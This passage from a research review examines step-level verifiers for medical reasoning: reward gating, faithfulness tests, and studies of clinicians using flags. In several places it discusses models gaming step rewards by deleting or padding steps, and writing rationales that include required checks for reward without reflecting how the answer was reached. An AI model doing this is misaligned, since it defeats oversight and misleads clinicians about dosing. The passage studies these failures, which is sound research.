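To counter gaming, VeriGate uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem is wrong. If some attempts are right and others wrong, only the final answers count. This condition matters most on hard problems. A writer that succeeds 5% of the time fails all of eight attempts about 66% of the time, which leaves outcome-only training with no difference in outcomes to learn from. Before training, the small writer failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems.

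When the condition holds, each step gets credit for the sum of its own score and all later scores, relative to the average for that problem. If scores lie between 0 and 1, deleting a step lowers this sum for the steps before it, so deletion no longer earns a bonus, though the sum may favour padding instead.

| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter writer | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
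| Product of step scores, always | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Product of step scores, only when every attempt fails | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| VeriGate's step credit, always | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| VeriGate's step credit, only when every attempt fails | 72.1% | 41.6% |

The condition prevented nearly all of the damage, even with the crude product reward. Its other benefits are modest. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 12% for a 7-billion-parameter writer, but that figure averages relative gains over six tests, and most of it comes from solving three of 30 competition problems instead of two. The larger writer lost at most a few points under the product reward, so gaming the reward does not always do as much damage.

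VeriGate's condition has a serious drawback for dosing. When the patient's clearance is 62, attempts that skip the kidney check still reach the right dose. If all the attempts are right, the writer learns nothing from them, and if only some are, a correct rationale that skips the check gets the same credit as one that includes it. The condition protects training from a bad checker by excluding the checker's scores in exactly the cases where outcome supervision misses an omission.

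*Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a related condition for questions about medical images. It added penalties for invalid steps only when the final answer was wrong, with the largest penalties on the earliest errors. Failures early in the reasoning fell from 58.6% to 13.4%. GPT-5-mini judged steps both in training and in the failure analysis, so some of that drop could reflect the judge's preferences.

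Rationales with fewer than four steps also receive a penalty, because short ones may omit essential diagnostic steps. The three-step veltracin rationale would lose 0.25 under this rule. Adding a sentence that repeats the usual dose would remove the penalty without supplying the missing kidney check.

The opposite condition may suit omissions better. Posterior GRPO, a programming method from Yang and colleagues, rewards good reasoning only when the final program is correct. In dosing, the method would compare rationales that all reach the right dose. A checker that could recognize the missing kidney check would score the complete rationale higher. A poor checker could still train the model towards worse style or content, but it could not reward the model for a wrong dose.

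None of these conditions helps if the model is rewarded for the wrong things. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates errors by the verifier from errors in the specification, and points out that a better verifier fixes only the first kind. Omitting the kidney rule from the list of required steps is an error in the specification.

### Whether the rationale shows how the model decided

Even a rationale that passes every check may not show how the model reached its answer. A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects the reasoning that produced the conclusion. The model might recommend 200 mg because most elderly patients in its training data received half doses, then add the kidney check because it is rewarded for including one. Every sentence would be true and the dose would follow from them, but the same habit could produce the wrong dose for an elderly patient with healthy kidneys.

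*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes verifiable reasoning from causally important reasoning. Reasoning is verifiable if a reader can work out the answer from it, which the study tests by having a separate model try to predict the answer from the question and the rationale. Reasoning is causally important if it affects the answer that the writer gives. The sound veltracin rationale could be verifiable without being causally important.

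Agreement between the steps and the conclusion does not establish faithfulness either. Pronesti and colleagues found that their best writer's rating matched the one implied by its own steps in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the best untrained model. A writer that produced the rating first and then added steps to fit it would also score well on this measure. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The writer's rating was correct in 87.9% of cases, but both correct and consistent with its steps in only 75.0%. That would make 12.9% of cases correct but inconsistent, when only 10.5% were inconsistent in total.

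A more direct test is to change the written clearance from 24 to 62 partway through the rationale and let the writer continue. If it still recommends 200 mg without comment, the written value probably had little influence on the dose. If it rereads the chart and corrects the value, the result is less informative, because the writer may be relying on both the chart and the written value.

Rewarding required steps makes this problem harder to see. Before such training, a written kidney check is some evidence that the model considered the patient's kidney function. Afterwards, the model may include the check in every rationale, whether or not it affects the dose. A pharmacist can still use the check to compare the stated clearance with the chart and confirm that 200 mg is right for this patient, but it is a much weaker reason to trust the model with the next patient.

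## Tests on natural rationales and with clinicians

Most results so far come from text in which researchers planted the errors. In a hospital, a checker would read text containing the model's own errors, and its flags would help only if a clinician acted on them. Few studies test checkers on such errors or test whether clinicians act on the flags, and their results are much weaker than those on planted errors.

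### Choosing the note that physicians prefer

Wang and colleagues trained a note checker on planted errors, and it picked the sound note in 98.8% of consultations. They also tested it on notes without planted errors. LLaMA-Clinic had written three notes for each of 80 consultations, and physicians had chosen the one they preferred. The checker scored the physicians' choice highest in 45 of the 80 consultations (56.2%). Gemini Pro 1.5, prompted as a judge, matched the physicians' choice in 40, and random guessing would match it in about 27.

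The lead over Gemini is small enough to be due to chance. The 56.2% is probably also a little too high, because the researchers tried many ways of training the checker and chose the version that did best on this test.

A physician choosing among three accurate notes may go by length or wording, so the drop from 98.8% to 56.2% doesn't mean that the checker misses 44% of errors. But a checker can clearly be much better at picking the sound note than at picking the one physicians prefer. Another version picked the sound note in 97.5% of consultations and the preferred note in only 43.8%.

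How the step scores were combined made a larger difference here than in mathematics. Multiplying them matched the physicians' choice 56.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the geometric mean, 45.0% for the lowest score and 37.5% for the sum. A product tends to favour short notes and a sum favours long ones, so part of the product's advantage may be that these physicians liked concise notes.

Wang and colleagues collected preferences from internists and from specialists in emergency medicine and in obstetrics and gynecology, but reported results only for the internists. The other two groups often disagreed with the internists about how long a note should be and whether it was for colleagues or patients, so a note that is complete for one specialty may have omissions for another.

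### Nine physicians and 2,000 notes per consultation

Wang and colleagues then had nine physicians compare notes that different versions of the checker had selected. LLaMA-Clinic wrote 2,000 notes for each of 40 consultations, and each version selected the one it ranked highest. The physicians read the conversation and two of the selected notes in random order, without knowing which version had selected each note. At least three physicians took part in each comparison, and the majority decided the winner.

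The researchers chose the versions to separate the two skills:

| Comparison | Preferred note picked in earlier test | Sound note picked in earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Better at both | 56.2% against 33.8% | 98.8% against 86.2% |
| Better at preferences only | 55.0% against 43.8% | 91.2% against 91.2% |
| Better at planted errors only | 45.0% against 45.0% | 96.2% against 86.2% |

The physicians favoured the better version's notes in all three comparisons, and skill at predicting preferences seemed to matter more than skill at spotting planted errors. The last comparison is the most encouraging for training on planted errors, because the version better at spotting them also selected better notes when nobody had planted errors. But 40 consultations provide only thin evidence, and the versions in each pair also differed in how the researchers had trained them.

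Every comparison was between two versions of the checker. None included a note picked at random, so the study doesn't show how much a physician gains from having a checker. The physicians also never saw the step scores.

### EviGen's verifier on natural rationales

Li and colleagues tested EviGen's verifier on unaltered rationales written by a model. Llama 3.1 70B wrote ten rationales for each of 300 patients, explaining the patient's predicted risk of dying within a year. The verifier ranked each patient's ten rationales by the product of their step scores. GPT-4o then judged whether each rationale's reasoning followed from the evidence it quoted.

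| Verifier's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the judge | 57% | 60% | 57% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 54% | 53% | 49% | 42% |

The lowest-ranked rationales passed 42% of the time and the others 54% on average. The gap of 12 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 18, so it is probably real. Pass rates show no steady trend across the other nine ranks. Each rank's pass rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so most of the differences among these nine could be chance.

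A gap of this size has little practical value. Discarding every patient's lowest-ranked rationale would remove about 12% of the failed rationales, compared with 10% if one were discarded at random. Keeping only each patient's top-ranked rationale would raise the pass rate from 53% to 57%. On planted errors, by contrast, the same verifier had scored the sound rationale above the corrupted one in 98.8% of pairs.

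Mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o, may account for some of the verifier's weak results. But the verifier learned from errors written by GPT-4o-mini, a closely related model, so it and GPT-4o could also miss the same errors, which would make the verifier look better than it is. Labels from clinicians would settle this, but Li and colleagues used a model because expert step labels are hard to get.

GPT-4o also received only the rationale, not the patient's record. It could flag a conclusion that went beyond the quoted evidence, but it couldn't detect important facts in the record that the rationale left out. If the veltracin rationale never quoted the patient's clearance, this judge would have no access to the value of 24. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about omitted facts.

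### Choosing answers by step score

The checker trained on MedPRMBench can also be tested on natural rationales. The comparison with Med-PRM included a vote on MedQA that weights each of 64 rationales by the score of its weakest step. Wu and colleagues also ran the vote on MedMCQA, and tried taking the answer from the highest-scoring rationale instead.

| Questions and model | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Highest-scoring rationale |
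|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.10% | 76.12% | 73.06% |
| MedQA, Meerkat 8B | 75.81% | 76.04% | 70.07% |
| MedQA, UltraMedical 8B | 78.00% | 79.10% | 78.79% |
| MedMCQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.59% | 62.85% | 61.22% |
| MedMCQA, Meerkat 8B | 62.71% | 63.23% | 60.46% |
| MedMCQA, UltraMedical 8B | 66.24% | 66.77% | 65.67% |

The scores improved the vote in all six comparisons, by 0.24 to 1.10 points, but only the largest gain was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Used alone, the scores did worse than plain voting in five of the six.

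The same scores can help a weighted vote but be unreliable for picking a single rationale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45 of 64 veltracin rationales recommend the correct dose, 200 mg, and score 0.6 on average, while the other 19 recommend 400 mg and average 0.9. The weighted vote favors 200 mg by 27 points to about 17, but the highest-scoring rationale probably recommends 400 mg. A vote can be right despite many wrong scores, but picking the top-scoring rationale tends to select the one the checker has overrated most.

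Rationales that skip a doubtful step could easily be among those, but Wu and colleagues didn't look at whether the winning rationales had omissions.

This test measures only whether the chosen answer was right. The researchers acknowledge that their planted errors may differ from natural ones. They suggest having physicians label errors that models made on their own, to show how many of them the checker catches.

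### What experts find in text that a checker has passed

Another way to measure misses is to have experts read what a checker accepted. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports such a review for answers based on the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines. Experts read 100 of the 14,274 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted, without knowing the automatic checks' results, and found five that were wrong.

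The sample deliberately included claims that a second AI judge had disputed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims, or about 450, were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. The mistakes were small but could matter to a patient. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another claim turned a moderate recommendation into a strong one.

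Experts found errors in 27.3% of the claims on which the second judge disagreed, compared with 2.2% of those sampled at random. A hospital with limited expert time could therefore have its experts first review the text on which two checkers disagree.

A low error rate among accepted claims is reassuring about what the answers contain, but it doesn't measure omissions because the sample includes only written claims.

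*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compares physicians with automatic checkers on whole messages. Physicians flagged at least one error in 57 of 100 AI-drafted replies to patients. A prompted checker flagged 43, and a version with retrieval flagged 36. The largest differences were in the kinds of error they reported:

| Errors flagged | Prompted checker | Checker with retrieval | Physicians |
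|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 43 | 36 | 54 |
| Communication and readability | 37 | 32 | 16 |

The automatic checkers reported about twice as many problems with wording as the physicians did, and fewer problems with clinical reasoning. These totals don't show whether the checkers and physicians flagged the same messages, so the checkers' recall could be lower than the totals suggest.

### Showing flags to clinicians

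No published trial appears to have tested whether clinicians make better decisions when the rationales they read carry step-level flags. Li and colleagues say they have not run such a trial for EviGen and describe their verifier as a preliminary screening tool.

The paper reports a pilot in which readers saw the verifier's output. Seven medical students reviewed explanations for the same 20 patients in three formats: EviGen's rationale with the verifier's results, an ordinary free-form explanation, and a bare list of evidence with scores. Each student rated each format from 1 to 5 on 30 statements.

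| Average rating | EviGen | Free-form explanation | Evidence list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 3.85 | 4.13 | 2.60 |
| Informativeness | 3.29 | 2.86 | 3.10 |
| Help with decisions | 3.76 | 3.19 | 2.74 |
| Trust | 3.12 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| All categories | 3.49 | 3.34 | 2.71 |

Six of the seven students preferred EviGen overall, though they found the free-form explanation easier to use. Trust ratings were almost the same.

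The students had no access to the patients' records, so they had to assume that the predictions were right and the quotations real. They couldn't check whether a flag was justified or notice an error that the verifier had missed. They also didn't rate a version of EviGen without flags, so the effect of the flags on the ratings can't be separated from that of the quotations and layout. Seven students are also not an adequate substitute for practising clinicians.

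A published EviGen rationale, shown as a clinician would see it, contains the claim that a patient with heart failure has "declining exercise tolerance", but the passage it quotes mentions only changes in weight. The verifier correctly flagged this as a possible hallucination, and the flag is easy to act on. The summary line at the bottom, "26 of 27 steps passed", could mislead because it counts only written steps. A veltracin rationale that omitted the kidney check could still show all of its steps as passed.

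Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, came closer to the missing trial, but with summaries of medical documents rather than rationales. Their system puts red flags on summary sentences that the source doesn't support. For omissions, it puts blue flags on source sentences that look important and seem to be missing from the summary. This neatly solves the problem that an omission leaves no sentence in the summary to flag. For the veltracin patient, a blue flag could mark the line of the chart that gives her clearance, but it couldn't reveal a rule that only the drug label contains or a test that nobody ran.

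The developers set the thresholds using documents with known omissions, so that on average no more than 15% of a document's true omissions go unflagged. Meeting that limit can require many flags. On conversations between doctors and patients, the system flagged 29% of the source sentences, and only about a third of those flags marked true omissions. On longer hospital records it flagged 62% to 66% of sentences, so a clinician would still have to read most of the record.

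In a preliminary study, three clinicians did 75 reviews, some with flags and some without. They found 50.4% of the omissions without flags. With flags, the clinicians and the software together found 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But the clinicians themselves found only 60.3% with flags, an increase that was not statistically significant.

On these figures, the flags added almost 29 percentage points of coverage, and the clinicians took up about 10 of them, roughly a third. If pharmacists responded the same way, a checker that flagged 53 of 100 missing kidney checks that they would otherwise overlook would lead them to notice about 18. Three clinicians are too few to estimate that fraction precisely, but a checker's recall alone overstates how much its flags help.

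### Correct advice that physicians left out

The NOHARM benchmark now includes a randomised trial of physicians working with an AI assistant. The trial gave them advice rather than flags, but it shows how much correct AI output gets lost between the screen and the final plan. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 generalist physicians in the United States, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six cases from the benchmark, two under each of three conditions:

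- **Conventional resources:** internet searches and medical references, but no AI tools.
- **AI assistance:** a chat window with GPT-5.4.
- **Any resource:** whatever the physician liked, including AI.

The order varied between physicians. The researchers scored all 606 plans against the benchmark's lists of appropriate and harmful actions, giving more weight to more dangerous errors. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources.

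These comparisons include physicians who had access to an assistant but ignored it. The gap between plans written with AI and those written without it was larger, but this is weaker evidence because physicians chose when to use it. Those who did may have been more skilled or had cases that suited it better.

Physicians with AI help still scored below the leading models working alone. The researchers read the 222 conversations with the assistant, which came from 72 of the 101 physicians. Physicians sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more didn't score higher. GPT-5.4 often recommended an appropriate action that the physician left out of the plan.

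Physicians also included good actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if each physician had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own plan, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the assistant's answers. Following every recommendation wouldn't be sensible, since some would be wrong, but the result shows that physicians left much of the useful advice unused.

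It is unclear why. A physician may have overlooked a recommendation, disagreed with it, or considered it too obvious to write down. The same strict grader that scored the models may have counted some implied actions as missing, so a real patient might still have received some of the advice graded as missing.

The trial still gives a reason to doubt that flags alone will correct omissions. GPT-5.4 told physicians what to do, but they often left it out. A *completeness label* supports only a vague flag, such as "something may be missing", which takes more work to act on because the physician first has to find out what is missing. A list of required checks could support a more specific flag, such as "no kidney function check: the chart gives a clearance of 24", which would take less effort.

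Flags might also work better than advice. A mark beside a doubtful dose is harder to overlook than one recommendation in a long answer, and a hospital could require the physician to respond to it. Neither possibility has been tested directly.

### When a checker raises no flag

Readers may also take the absence of a flag as a sign that a rationale is sound. A study of citations suggests how much such a sign can matter.

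Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

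Whether the physicians changed their minds depended heavily on the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

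When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the apparent support at random, so a wrong answer that already sounded convincing may have made its citation look better too. Still, the physicians could reject bad advice, and they did so much less often when something on the screen seemed to confirm it.

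A clean result from a checker could have the same effect. A pharmacist who would have looked up the veltracin patient's kidney function might skip that step because the checker raised no flag. If that happened often enough, the harm from omissions the checker missed could outweigh the benefit of the ones it caught.

A trial could measure both effects by giving pharmacists natural rationales together with the charts and drug labels. Some pharmacists would see no checker output, some step-level flags, and some flags that also named any missing check. Some rationales would need to have omissions that the checker had missed, because only those can show whether a clean result makes pharmacists less careful. The main outcome should be whether the patient gets the right dose, since a pharmacist can notice a flag, trust the system more because of it, and still prescribe 400 mg.
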